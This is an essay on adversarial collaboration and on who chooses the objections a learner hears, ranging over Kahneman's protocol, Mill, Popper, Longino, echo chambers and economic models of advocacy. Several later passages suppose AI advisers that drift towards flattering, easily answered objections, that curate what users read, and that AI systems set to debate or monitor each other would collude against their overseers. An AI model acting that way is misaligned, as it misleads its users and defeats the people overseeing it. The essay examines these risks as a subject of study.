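# Adversarial collaboration between opposing camps, and who decides which objections a learner hears

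## What adversarial collaboration is, and the problem of one party choosing the objections

Adversarial collaboration is a method in which people who disagree about a question research it together. They design a test that both sides accept as fair, agree before seeing any data which claims each result would count against, and publish the outcome jointly. Psychologists developed the method for disputes between research groups, and neuroscientists have since used it to test rival theories of consciousness. No camp decides alone how its own claims will be challenged. This is relevant to the wider problem of how much a belief's surviving objections should raise our confidence in it when a single party chose those objections.

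A student comes to think, over months of conversation with a tutor, that eating meat is wrong. The tutor raises six objections to this view, and she works out an answer to each. She ends up trusting the view more than if she had only read it, because she has tested it. Whether she should depends on how the tutor chose the six objections. The student is the learner here, the person whose belief the objections are supposed to test, though a learner can also be a group or a whole public. The tutor is a curator of objections, who decides which ones she hears, in what form and in what order. A tutor could use the same method to defend eating meat, or to teach a factual claim, such as that minimum wages destroy jobs.

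### Misleading without a false statement

The simplest way to slant a list of objections is to leave one out. Harvesting crops also kills animals, so someone might argue that a vegetarian diet does less good than it seems. If the tutor never mentions this objection, the student has no way to notice that it is missing, since she did not draw up the list.

He can also put an objection in a weak version. People do say "People have always eaten meat", and it is easy to answer. It is much harder to answer a careful argument that animals lack the sort of interest in their own future that makes killing wrong. A student who has answered the slogan may believe she has answered all the arguments of that kind. Professional researchers do this to each other. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics who gave adversarial collaboration its name, complained in *Adversarial Collaboration*,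 a lecture for the website Edge, that critics commonly summarise a position as a caricature, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the position destroyed.

The order and timing of objections matter as well. If the tutor starts with several easy ones, the student learns to expect that an answer always exists. He can save the hardest one until she has changed her diet and told her friends, when she has something to lose by giving up the belief. He can also tell her, before she meets any critics, that several of them take money from the meat industry. This may be true, but it extends his influence to objections he does not control, because she will discount them when she hears them from someone else.

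This can happen without bad intent. In the same lecture, Kahneman argued that when theorists plan experiments, their intuition picks out the ones likely to succeed, and that they do not fully realise how far this favours their own theories. They end up choosing which objections their own work faces. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) write in *Keep your enemies close* that behavioural scientists can also pick the working definition of a concept that shields a favoured theory from rejection.

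Preregistration, which means publicly recording predictions and analysis plans before the data come in, limits what researchers can do afterwards, but they still write the plan themselves. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) make this point in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* about the reforms that followed psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings did not hold up when studies were repeated. Openness about methods does not ensure that anyone has considered when an effect should disappear, and even a large team exploring those conditions may measure the wrong things if nobody on it has a competing view.

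### What survival is worth

Suppose the student's belief has a 50% chance of being true before any testing, and imagine 200 such beliefs, 100 true and 100 false. "Toppling" a belief means raising an objection that makes the student give it up.

If the tutor picks only objections that the learner can answer, every belief survives, including the false ones. Of the 200 surviving beliefs, 100 are true, so the probability that a surviving belief is true is still 50%. Even if she answered a thousand objections chosen this way, she would learn a lot about the arguments but nothing about whether the belief is true.

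Now let an independent opponent choose, one who would topple a false belief 60% of the time and a true one 10% of the time (true beliefs sometimes fall, because a learner may fail to find the right answer). This opponent leaves 40 false beliefs standing and 90 true ones. The chance that a survivor is true is 90 out of 130, or about 69%. In the notation of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

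P(true | survived) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

Suppose instead that the opponent is sincere but shares the tutor's blind spot, and so overturns only 20% of false beliefs. Then 80 false beliefs and 90 true ones survive, and survival raises the probability that a belief is true to 90 out of 170, about 53%.

| Who chooses the objections | False beliefs that survive, of 100 | True beliefs that survive, of 100 | Chance that a survivor is true |
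|---|---|---|---|
| A curator who picks only answerable ones | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| An independent opponent | 40 | 90 | 69% |
| An opponent with the curator's blind spot | 80 | 90 | 53% |

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values. A test is informative to the extent that false beliefs fail it more often than true ones do. An opponent who is merely forceful does not help much. If he persuaded the learner to abandon 60% of her false beliefs and, through rhetorical skill alone, 50% of her true ones, a belief she kept would have a 56% chance of being true. The table also shows what happens if she mistakes a curated test for an independent one. She will be 69% confident in a belief that deserves 50%, and she will not be able to detect the error from her experience of answering objections.

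### The procedure

Kahneman called the method "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research". He wanted it to replace the usual exchange in journals, in which a critic publishes an attack, the target replies and the critic answers the reply. He made his fullest early plea for it in *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (Kahneman, 2003), a personal history of his collaborations and controversies. In a passage reproduced in Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, he proposed that journal editors require critics and their targets "to make a good-faith effort to explore differences constructively", and said he hoped the practice would become standard. Two decades later Clark, who co-founded a project at the University of Pennsylvania to promote the method, found it still rare. Ferguson doubts that scholars who have spent years trying to destroy each other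 will want to spend several more working together.

Adversarial collaboration was practised before it had that name. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented the approach as new, but the organisational psychologist Edwin Locke wrote to point out that he had already taken part in such a project with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, and the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001). The paper remains useful because it contains a full protocol and the dispute behind it was small enough to follow step by step.

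That dispute concerned a fictional woman named Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of political activism. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People made a similar error when they estimated how many women in a group like Linda fit each description, provided that different people judged the two descriptions. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording misled people. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean people who are one or the other, just as "friends and colleagues" at a party need not all be both.

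The first step is to state the dispute in terms each side recognises. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at Pennsylvania asks participants to describe each other's positions until both feel fairly characterised, which directly addresses the weak-version problem. In the Linda case, this narrowed a long argument about human rationality to a question about one phrase. Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but denied that the people in his experiment had misread it.

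Then the parties *agree on the test*. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would make the either-or reading unlikely. Kahneman accepted it, so neither could later complain that the other had chosen a loaded wording.

Next they *write down what each result would count against*. Hertwig expected the error to disappear with the new phrase, and Kahneman expected it to remain. In their protocol, Mellers and colleagues also ask participants to look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and to say in advance how they would interpret a result they did not expect. Kahneman had learned why this matters from an earlier series of experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Each would agree that a certain outcome would contradict their own theory, then promptly explain it away when it occurred. He called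 this the "15 IQ point benefit". A written record does not prevent people from explaining results away, but it lets readers see when they do.

*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* was a collaboration between two proponents of an earlier controversial finding, two critics and a referee. The proponents preregistered 20% as the level of student support for restrictions that they would regard as a problem. The team acknowledged that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stopped the proponents from changing it after seeing the results.

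When the parties don't trust each other enough, they appoint an arbiter, a neutral third person who settles disagreements over design and often collects the data. Friends can manage without one. Kahneman told Big Think that they may simply agree to write up the results "in two voices". He and Hertwig needed an arbiter, and chose Barbara Mellers because both trusted her. The protocol gives the arbiter a lot of power. She controls the data, limits how much each side may write, and has the casting vote on where to publish. She could therefore become a curator herself, but both camps have to accept her, which protects against either one installing an ally.

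The parties also accept beforehand that the initial study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one further experiment. This is partly a concession to people who find it hard to accept defeat, but it also lets the side that did badly test any objection it thought of after seeing the results.

Finally, they *publish whatever the outcome*. All participants sign one article that sets out the results and their shared conclusions, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. This is perhaps the most valuable part for a learner, because she gets each side's case in its own words and neither side can withhold a result it dislikes. She should not expect the article to settle the dispute, though. Hertwig and Kahneman, for example, finished their project without agreeing.

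The procedure assumes a question that evidence can answer. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) recommends it for falsifiable claims and warns that it probably works less well where people disagree about what to value or what counts as evidence. Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, adds that emphasizing experiments leaves out much of what moves people in moral disputes, such as identity and lived experience. So the student's question about meat only partly fits the method. Two camps could jointly test how many animals die in crop fields, but they could not test in the same way whether those deaths matter.

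### Debate, devil's advocacy and red teaming

Several better-known practices also set one side against another, and they differ from adversarial collaboration in who controls the attack.

In a debate, each side raises its own objections, so an opponent can supply those a curator would have left out. But the debaters have not agreed on a test. Neither has said what would count against their own position, and each can still attack a weak version of the other's. A listener may learn little more than who argued better.

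A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view, even if nobody in the room disagrees with it. The advocate may still argue well, but has less reason to look for the most damaging objection than a real dissenter would, and has nothing to lose when the group moves on. Psychologists have compared assigned and authentic dissent in experiments.

Red teaming means recruiting people to find the faults in one's own plan, product or study. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, treats it as related to adversarial collaboration and recommends it for catching errors early. Red teaming can be very effective at that, but one side commissions the red team and usually decides what it may examine, how long it has and who reads the findings. Someone who chooses which objections a learner hears could employ an excellent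 red team and pass on only the faults he has already repaired.

### One adviser for a whole society

A human tutor's omissions do limited damage because the student has other sources. Her next teacher leaves out different things, and a relative may raise an argument the tutor avoided. An AI system that advised or taught most of a society would weaken this protection. The people it taught would all miss the same arguments, and fewer people could supply them.

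Agreement would also lose much of its value as evidence. If a million people each report that a belief withstood every objection they heard, but one system selected the objections for all of them, their reports are closer to one test of the belief than a million. If the system selected objections that were answerable, the belief has not been tested.

Such a system could also tailor its choice of objections to each person. A textbook author has to guess what readers can answer, but a system that has talked with someone for years has a good record of which arguments she finds easy and which have shaken her. It also controls the order and timing of the objections across those conversations. She could ask for the strongest objection she has not yet heard, but the same system would choose what to tell her. This could happen without the developers planning it. A system that learned to leave its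 users satisfied might well drift towards objections they can answer, and the developers might know no more than the users about what was missing.

There are two broad remedies. One relies on rival human factions, such as parties, churches, professions and schools of thought, each with its own reasons to find what the others leave out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has extended Kahneman's idea in this direction, from science to the design of the US Constitution. The other remedy sets AI systems against each other, as in AI debate, where two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. Both remedies are meant to move the learner from the first row of the table to the second, but either could leave her in the third. Factions that grew up in one culture may overlook the same things, and so may two AI systems trained on much the same text.

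## Arguments for and against relying on opposing camps

The second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is still the best-known argument for letting people hear objections from the opponents themselves. The tutor who taught his student that eating meat is wrong might say that he knows meat-eaters' arguments and presents them fairly, so she loses nothing by hearing them from him. Mill considered much the same defence and rejected it.

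### Hearing objections from people who believe them

Mill thought that in morals, religion and politics, about three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. Someone who has never heard the arguments for rival views is therefore missing most of the case for her own, even if she is right. He thought geometry was different because there is nothing to say on the other side, so a student can understand a theorem by following its proof even if nobody has ever denied it.

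Mill argued that a learner should not rely on her own teachers for the objections to her views, because they supply the refutations along with them. She has to hear the objections from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". His explanation is partly that a believer will put an objection in its most persuasive form, though a skilled tutor might match that. He has a better argument a little later, when he discusses the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them and kept those books from almost everyone else. Even if somebody competent had answered every objection, Mill asked, how could anyone know that an answer was satisfactory if the objector had no opportunity to show that it was not?

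The objection about animals killed in harvesting shows why that opportunity matters. Suppose the tutor does raise it, and the student answers that livestock eat crops too, so a meat diet probably kills more animals. The tutor is satisfied and moves on. A real opponent would reply that some cattle graze on land nobody ploughs, and the student would need another answer. The tutor can state an objection at full strength and still end the discussion while his own side is ahead.

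Where an important truth has no sincere opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He also regretted that modern education had nothing to replace Socratic questioning or the disputations of medieval schools.

He also admitted that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an enemy has stated it. The benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". So his argument depends on opponents who hold the other view and can speak freely, and on a listener who hears both sides before committing to one. The student was such a listener when her lessons began, but she is closer to being a partisan once she has changed her diet and told her friends.

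Mill was thinking of moral questions, and his argument doesn't require an outside fact that shows who was right. It supports the claim that a student who has argued with a sincere meat-eater will understand her own position better and have some grounds for preferring it, but not that the better position tends to win such arguments. Mill thought that most often each side held part of the truth. He believed that educated people in the eighteenth century were nearer the truth than Rousseau, but admired civilisation so much that they needed his attacks on it to see the worth of a simpler life. Similarly, a defender of meat might be wrong about factory farms and right about herders who have no other way to live.

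### Objectivity without impartial people

Mill's bystander has to be fair-minded, but Karl Popper argued that science can be objective even if no individual scientist is. He wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" (the passage is available in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016). If a scientist is completely sure of her theory, her competitors will treat her certainty as a challenge and try to find what is wrong with the theory, whatever her authority.

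The competitors also need a way to end their disputes. Popper said they accept experience as "the impartial arbiter". He meant public experience, such as an experiment that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat, as opposed to private aesthetic or religious experience. The joint study of the Linda problem worked this way. Hertwig and Kahneman were both partisans, but neither could control how many people made the error when they read the new phrase.

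Popper's argument depends on that arbiter, and a purely moral question does not seem to have one. Two people can watch the same film of a slaughterhouse, and one feels horror while the other feels mild discomfort. Neither can repeat the other's reaction to check it. They can still criticise each other freely, but we have no particular reason to expect the criticism to favour the correct view. Popper's argument does apply to the factual parts of the dispute, such as whether lame chickens will choose feed containing a painkiller.

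In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that even in science, data never determine a theory by themselves. A correlation is evidence for a particular cause only if we make certain background assumptions, and scientists easily overlook an assumption that everyone in their field shares. Critics with a different point of view can point it out.

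Longino sets four conditions for a community whose agreement deserves to count as knowledge, so contact with critics is not enough by itself. The community must have publicly recognised forums for criticism. It must also show what she calls uptake, changing its beliefs over time in response to critics rather than merely tolerating them. It must have public standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must have equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters. This does not give everyone an equal say on every matter, since training and past record still count. A tutor who invited a cattle farmer to his class every year, listened politely and then taught the same lesson as before would provide a forum without uptake.

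The condition about shared standards causes some trouble because it lets a community select which objections to its own work it must answer. Longino says that shared standards oblige a community to attend to criticism that bears on its aims, and that they also limit which criticisms it has to attend to. Some limit is necessary because no group can answer everybody. But a society of livestock scientists whose aim is cheaper meat could set aside an objection about the interests of animals as irrelevant to that aim, and by its own standards it would be correct. Longino replies that outsiders may apply the standards too, and that people can criticise the standards themselves. But to criticise a standard, they have to appeal to some other standard or value that the community holds fixed for the time being.

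In *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, Freedman (2009) makes the related objection that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. She concludes that Longino has given a good political reason for wanting diverse scientific communities, rather than the epistemic reason she intended. This objection seems too strong for factual questions, because Longino treats observation and experiment as the firmest grounds for judging a theory. It is harder to answer for moral questions. If both camps in the dispute over meat came to agree after meeting all four conditions, the student would know that nobody had forced the agreement, but not whether it was correct.

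Longino's account is nevertheless more useful than Popper's for a moral question, because it requires only that both camps share some standards. Most people who argue about meat accept that people should be consistent and that an animal's suffering counts for something, and a critic can base many objections on those two standards.

### Discrediting an objection before it arrives

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that an objection will have its effect once the learner hears it. Mill saw one exception, complaining that abuse of people who hold unpopular opinions deters others from listening to them. More recent philosophers have explained how this happens.

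C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members do not hear outside views, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, whose members may hear them often but have learned to distrust everyone outside the group. Contact with outsiders can end a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may leave members' beliefs unchanged or even strengthen them, since the members expected the attack.

Endre Begby calls one technique that produces this effect evidential preemption. A speaker makes a claim, warns the listener that she will soon meet evidence against it, and suggests that the evidence is misleading or that he has already taken it into account. The tutor did this when he told the student that several critics take money from the meat industry. On Begby's account, the student can fall for this without being foolish. If she is justified in trusting the tutor about meat, she is normally justified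 in trusting his assessment of the evidence, including evidence she has not seen.

In the earlier example, an independent opponent toppled 60 of 100 false beliefs and 10 of 100 true ones, which left each survivor with a 69% chance of being true. Suppose now that a warning leads learners to dismiss three out of every four of the objections that would otherwise have changed their minds. The opponent will topple only 15 false beliefs and, on average, 2.5 true ones. The chance that a survivor is true falls to

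97.5 / (97.5 + 85) ≈ 0.53

She has heard out a real opponent, yet she gets about what she would from one who shared the tutor's blind spot. The critics may also say exactly what the tutor predicted, which will probably make her trust him more. It should not make her more confident in his view of meat, because the critics would have said the same thing whether or not he was right.

Some warnings of this kind are honest and useful. A doctor who tells a patient to expect false claims on a website that sells miracle cures is also discrediting evidence in advance, but the patient can at least check whether the website's earlier claims turned out to be true. Moral critics have no such record. They are usually accused of bad character, often with no evidence except that they hold the disputed view. If the tutor says that only callous people think an animal's death does not matter, everyone who expresses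 that view will seem to prove him right.

Nguyen thinks that people usually leave echo chambers because they have come to trust someone outside, and that better arguments alone are rarely enough. If so, the jointly signed article that ends an adversarial collaboration has an advantage over a debate, because a camp will find it harder to dismiss a finding as enemy propaganda when its own members have signed it.

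### Two curators with separate audiences

A second tutor across the street might teach that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and choose the objections just as carefully. The two camps would criticize each other, but every student on both sides would have answered every objection she heard. The two groups cannot both be right, yet their students would be equally confident. The second camp would help no one, because no student attends both classes. Economists' theorems about competing advocates assume a judge who hears all of them, and Mill's bystander also hears every side.

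Modern media audiences separate easily. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society, discussed the evidence on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and finds it mixed. Almost nobody wants a service that openly offers to lie to them. But when people can choose their news, they seem to prefer news that confirms what they already think, and many who follow politics closely do so because they enjoy hearing that their side is right. Shulman expects some people to make the harmless-sounding request that an AI help them keep their good values or their faith. The AI could then arrange what they read and whom they talk to, and one of its early steps might be to stop them from thinking about how its makers set it up.

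AI would also make false views easier to argue for. Very few scientists will defend the claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old, so its supporters struggle to produce much convincing material. Shulman argues that with plentiful AI labour, even a tiny sect could have a deep, consistent and well-written body of propaganda.

Suppose that each political camp has an AI adviser that shares its outlook, and that another adviser is more accurate but slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. The partisan advisers might teach their users to distrust it. People bet on the advisers' predictions, and at first bets on the accurate one make a lot of money. The partisan advisers then become more accurate on questions that events will soon settle, and keep their users' loyalty on everything else. Committed followers are hard to convert, so each camp focuses on people who have not yet chosen. Eventually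 hardly any are left, and each adviser's followers let it make more and more of their decisions.

This story is speculative, and it may overestimate how willing people are to close themselves off. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought the idea would disturb most of the people he knows. Shulman expects AI to greatly improve public understanding on balance, with most people converging on the truth about empirical questions. That is less reassuring in the case of the two tutors, because nobody could settle a bet on whether eating meat is wrong, so the advisers would never have to improve their answers to that question.

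### AI advice that rival parties could trust

Shulman has also considered how opposing sides could come to rely on AI advice. A government that asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI would have reason to be suspicious of an answer that favoured OpenAI. He recommends that people trusted by each faction help build, train or audit the systems. Republicans in the United States might more readily believe Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, than a model built by people they see as political opponents, although Shulman was unsure how much Grok differed from other chatbots in practice. He said it would be especially useful if Grok gave conservatives true information they did not expect and ChatGPT did the same for progressives.

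Once the technology is mature, each party could train its own system to make accurate predictions and then compare the answers. Shulman expects the systems to agree on questions that have a factual answer. He compares this to scientists of every religion reaching the same conclusions about the age of the dinosaurs, despite their religions' incompatible creation stories. A voter who could not follow the technical work could still see that people with opposed interests had reached the same result.

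Checking is harder earlier, when one country or company is well ahead. The others have no system good enough to check the leader's, and the leader will not want to hand over a model that gives it much of its bargaining power. Even a full copy might not help, because inspectors cannot reliably find every hidden flaw or piece of sabotage in a large system. Shulman suggests that the weaker party use its own models to cross-examine the stronger party's. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a less capable model might still catch a more capable one in a lie, provided both sides enforced strict rules about consistency and evidence. He claims only that this might close part of the gap, perhaps on some critical questions.

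Shulman proposes using opposition between camps mainly to check that an AI is honest. He thinks a contest between partisan fact-checkers is better than no debate, because it imposes some discipline, but that a reliable source would be much better. If his plan succeeded, all the camps would have systems that gave the same answers, and the student would again have, in effect, one adviser. She would be protected by the variety of people who had audited it. This seems reasonable for a factual question, such as how many animals die in crop fields. But on a moral question, the auditors could all check that the adviser was not favouring its maker and still overlook an argument that none of them took seriously.

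A government whose AI could analyse policy far better than anyone else's could make claims that the opposition couldn't check. One proposal is to give AI companies, governments and opposition parties access to the strongest advisory systems at about the same time, so that each can check what the others say. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to build weapons, could be removed first if necessary. There is also a case for starting early, because people may accept a method more readily before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict, much as the parties to an adversarial collaboration agree on the test before they see the data. These checks would not reach a voter who listens to only one party, but they would make that party's leaders somewhat more careful about what they told her.

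### Whether AI systems would stay opposed

Some proposals rely on AI systems to watch or argue against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, think such proposals would fail. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude. They compare the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding those who inform on the others. The children would soon lose control once the sociopaths could take the rewards for themselves.

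They also object more generally that if you cannot get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help, and that a complicated arrangement makes it harder to see where it will fail. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but one that clever may be untrustworthy too.

Other researchers reply that nobody should assume collusion among many different systems. Developers could give the systems different training, information and goals, and have some propose answers and others find faults. Collusion is harder to sustain when it requires more systems and when those systems have less in common, and a single critic that does not take part might expose it. On this view, people who dismiss such arrangements need to argue that very capable systems would cooperate against their users whatever their design.

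The reply does show that calling collusion "inevitable" requires more support than people usually give. But it establishes only that a set of non-colluding systems could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what developers will actually build, possibly in a hurry and with no chance to learn from a first failure. It may be cheaper for a company to fill every role with copies of one model, and copies make poor opponents. The disagreement is sharpest for systems far more capable than their human overseers, and it matters less for two present-day chatbots arguing about diet.

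The problem is harder to detect when the question is moral. If two AI advisers both misled the student about how many animals die in harvesting, a survey of the fields could expose them, but no survey would reveal that both had left out the best argument against her view. This could happen without collusion, since each system might have failed to learn the argument.

### What opposition can test in a moral dispute

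Shulman is more hopeful about moral questions than most of these arguments would justify. Wiblin asked him how anyone could train an AI on a question like "what is the good?" when no result ever shows whether the AI's answer was right. Shulman proposed testing rules of reasoning on questions whose answers we know, then applying the rules that work to questions whose answers we don't know. One such rule is to ask whether you would judge an argument the same way if it helped the other political side. Researchers could make the rules more robust by rewarding an AI for getting a falsehood past the rules and checking whether it succeeds.

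Shulman also pointed out that people have often defended moral positions with claims that were false or made no sense. Opponents of women's entry into a profession used to argue that women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, he said, there would have been no point in barring them. An opposing camp has good reason to look for mistakes like this, and anyone can confirm them without first deciding which moral position is right.

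The remaining difficulty is measuring how often an opponent overturns false beliefs and true ones, since the example of 200 beliefs used invented rates. For factual beliefs, researchers could estimate the real rates by testing the opponent on questions that experts have already settled. They cannot do this for purely moral beliefs, because nobody has an agreed list of the false ones. Shulman's proposal amounts to measuring the rates on factual questions and assuming that they apply to moral ones too. That is plausible for skills that both kinds of question require, such as noticing a contradiction or a double standard, but much less plausible for judgements about what matters.

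An opponent could show the student, for instance, that the principle she uses against eating meat would also forbid the pest control that protects her vegetables. She would then have to change the principle or give up the vegetables. If she changes it and the new version holds up in every case her opponents can think of, she has a consistent position and knows the relevant facts, which is more than she got from her tutor's six objections. But an opponent who gives no weight to an animal's future may have done the same work on his own principle, and a bystander couldn't tell from their exchange so far which of them to believe.

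## Formal models of advocates with opposed interests

A bystander who listens to two camps arguing about meat can only weigh what they tell her. Economists have worked out when people with a stake in a decision will reveal what they know to the person making it, and computer scientists have proved similar results about AI systems that argue before a judge. These results are theorems, so applying them to a real dispute mostly means checking whether their assumptions hold.

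### What a sceptical learner can get from one tutor

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies people who can stay silent or be vague but cannot make a false claim undetected, because the listener can verify what they say.

Suppose the tutor knows how many small animals die when a farmer harvests a hectare of wheat. The number is from one to five, and he wants his student to think it is low. He can prove the exact figure, make a true but imprecise statement such as "no more than four", or say nothing.

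A sceptical student reasons that the tutor would have proved the figure was one if he could, so his silence means it is at least two. A tutor whose figure is two would rather prove it than let her suspect three, four or five. The same reasoning rules out three and then four, so silence can only mean five. She treats loose statements the same way and reads "no more than four" as four. The tutor therefore gains nothing by holding back, and she learns the true figure without hearing from anyone else. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a listener like this may not need competing sources.

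A naive student takes what she hears at face value. If the tutor says nothing, she keeps her original guess of three. He tells her the figure when it is one or two and keeps quiet when it is four or five, so she is wrong whenever the truth is inconvenient for him.

Scepticism works here because the student knows that the tutor has the figure and could easily prove it, which way he wants her to lean, and what the worst possible answer is. If he might never have looked for the figure, his silence could be innocent. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who secretly decides how much to find out and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but doesn't learn what the sender chose not to look into.

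Objections are harder to handle than harvest figures, because the tutor can prove that an objection exists by stating it, but he can't prove that no stronger one exists. If the student assumes the worst about his silence, she will conclude that he is hiding a decisive objection, and he can't reassure her even if he has told her everything. If she doesn't, she is naive again.

### What a second camp adds, and when it adds nothing

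A naive learner can do much better if several informed parties want different things. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and sophistication. The proof is short. Suppose she is about to settle on a mistaken answer. If some party would prefer the correct one and can prove the facts, that party will speak up, so the mistake cannot last. This requires the following:

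- Nobody can get her to accept a false statement.
- For every mistaken answer she might reach, at least one informed party prefers the correct answer.
- That party knows all the relevant facts and can prove them at little or no cost.
- She hears every party, and each can foresee or respond to what the others reveal.
- Once she has the facts, she draws the right conclusion from them.

The "correct" answer here is the one she would give if she knew everything the parties know, so facts that no party has discovered don't affect it.

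Suppose the student has to decide, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strictly society should apply a rule against killing animals for food. Camp A, a vegetarian campaign group, wants the highest answer possible, and camp B, a livestock farmers' association, wants the lowest. She starts at 5. Both camps know the same four pieces of evidence. Evidence that fish feel more pain than she thought would raise her answer by 2, and evidence that few people need meat for their health would raise it by 1. Evidence that some herders have no other way to feed themselves would lower it by 3, and evidence that animals die in crop fields would lower it by 1.

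She then has to decide how much authority the two camps should have over what schools teach about food. She again starts at 5 with four pieces of evidence, but this time both camps want a higher answer.

| | How strictly to apply the rule | How much authority the camps should have |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a higher answer | +2, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Evidence for a lower answer | −3, −1 | −3, −2 |
| Her answer after hearing only camp A | 8 | 7 |
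| Her answer after hearing only camp B | 1 | 7 |
| Her answer after hearing both | 4 | 7 |
| Her answer if she had all the evidence | 4 | 2 |

On the moral rule, each camp reveals what the other leaves out, so the learner reaches the right answer without being suspicious of anyone. On the question of authority, adding a second camp makes no difference. Her answer of 7 is wrong, but neither camp would prefer that she answer 2, so neither mentions the evidence against 7.

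The learner may also be more confident in the second answer than in the first, because two groups that have just spent an hour contradicting each other now agree. Their agreement isn't evidence for the answer, since they would have agreed whatever the facts were. Whether two camps are opponents depends on the question, but after watching them argue over one question, she can easily assume that they will check each other on the next.

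A third party could help, such as teachers who would lose control of their lessons. They might want a lower answer, and they would need only the evidence and a chance to be heard. It would also help if each camp wanted authority at the other's expense, because each would then expose the other's failings, though probably not the ones they share. Rival political parties are in much the same position when both benefit from rules that keep new parties off the ballot.

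Even when interests are opposed, the result can weaken if disclosing evidence takes money or effort. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that a learner can then be worse off with more people informing her. Each of them expects the others' evidence to bring her closer to what he believes, so he has less reason to disclose his own. This matters for difficult objections, which may take months to develop properly.

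### Paying two partisans to look for evidence

In the models so far, the camps already have the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers how to get it found, and compares hiring one neutral investigator with hiring two partisans who each look for evidence on one side. In the basic model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, and the employer can tie pay only to the decision that follows.

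A hypothetical school board can put more meat on its lunch menu, put less, or leave the menu alone. Looking for evidence on one side takes a week and succeeds 40% of the time. If the board gets evidence on only one side, it changes the menu in that direction. It leaves the menu alone if it gets no evidence, or if it gets evidence on both sides, because the two cancel.

The board cannot motivate a neutral investigator by paying him when the menu stays the same, since he could earn that by doing nothing. So it offers him a bonus if the menu changes. If he investigates one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he investigates both, his chance of ending up with evidence on exactly one side is

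2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

The second week of work adds only eight percentage points to his chance of earning the bonus, because anything he finds may cancel what he found before. To make that week worthwhile for him, the bonus must be at least 12.5 weeks' pay. The board then expects to pay six weeks' wages for two weeks' work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough. If he finds something in the first week, he has a strong incentive to stop.

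Suppose the board instead hires two partisans and pays each a bonus only if the decision goes her way. A partisan who works has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of getting it, and one who does nothing has no chance. A bonus of about 4.2 weeks' pay is enough, because each then expects to earn one week's wages for one week's work. The board gets both searches for a third of the price. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. The neutral investigator's findings can cancel each other out, while each partisan wants to find as much as she can for her own side.

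*Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, drops the odd restriction on pay and allows contracts that pay for the information itself. It still finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side. An investigator who wants to know the truth for its own sake might do both searches for a flat fee, but neither model gives much weight to such a person.

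This gives some support to Mill's preference for people who defend a view in earnest. A tutor who must find both the objections to a view and the answers to them is in the same position as the neutral investigator, because a strong objection undermines the lesson he has already prepared. But a partisan who finds evidence against her own side has reason to hide it, so the board must rely on the other partisan to find it too. If both partisans stood to gain from the same decision, the board would pay for two searches for evidence on the same side.

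### More voices and less information

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that adding another camp can increase or reduce the amount of information a learner gets. In their models, nobody has private knowledge at the start. Each sender chooses what information to produce, as a camp does when it decides which study to fund, and the learner sees all the results.

They also identified the condition under which competing senders give the learner at least as much information as they would if they agreed on a joint plan, whatever they want her to believe. Each sender must be able, acting alone, to produce any more informative outcome that the group could produce together, no matter what the other senders do.

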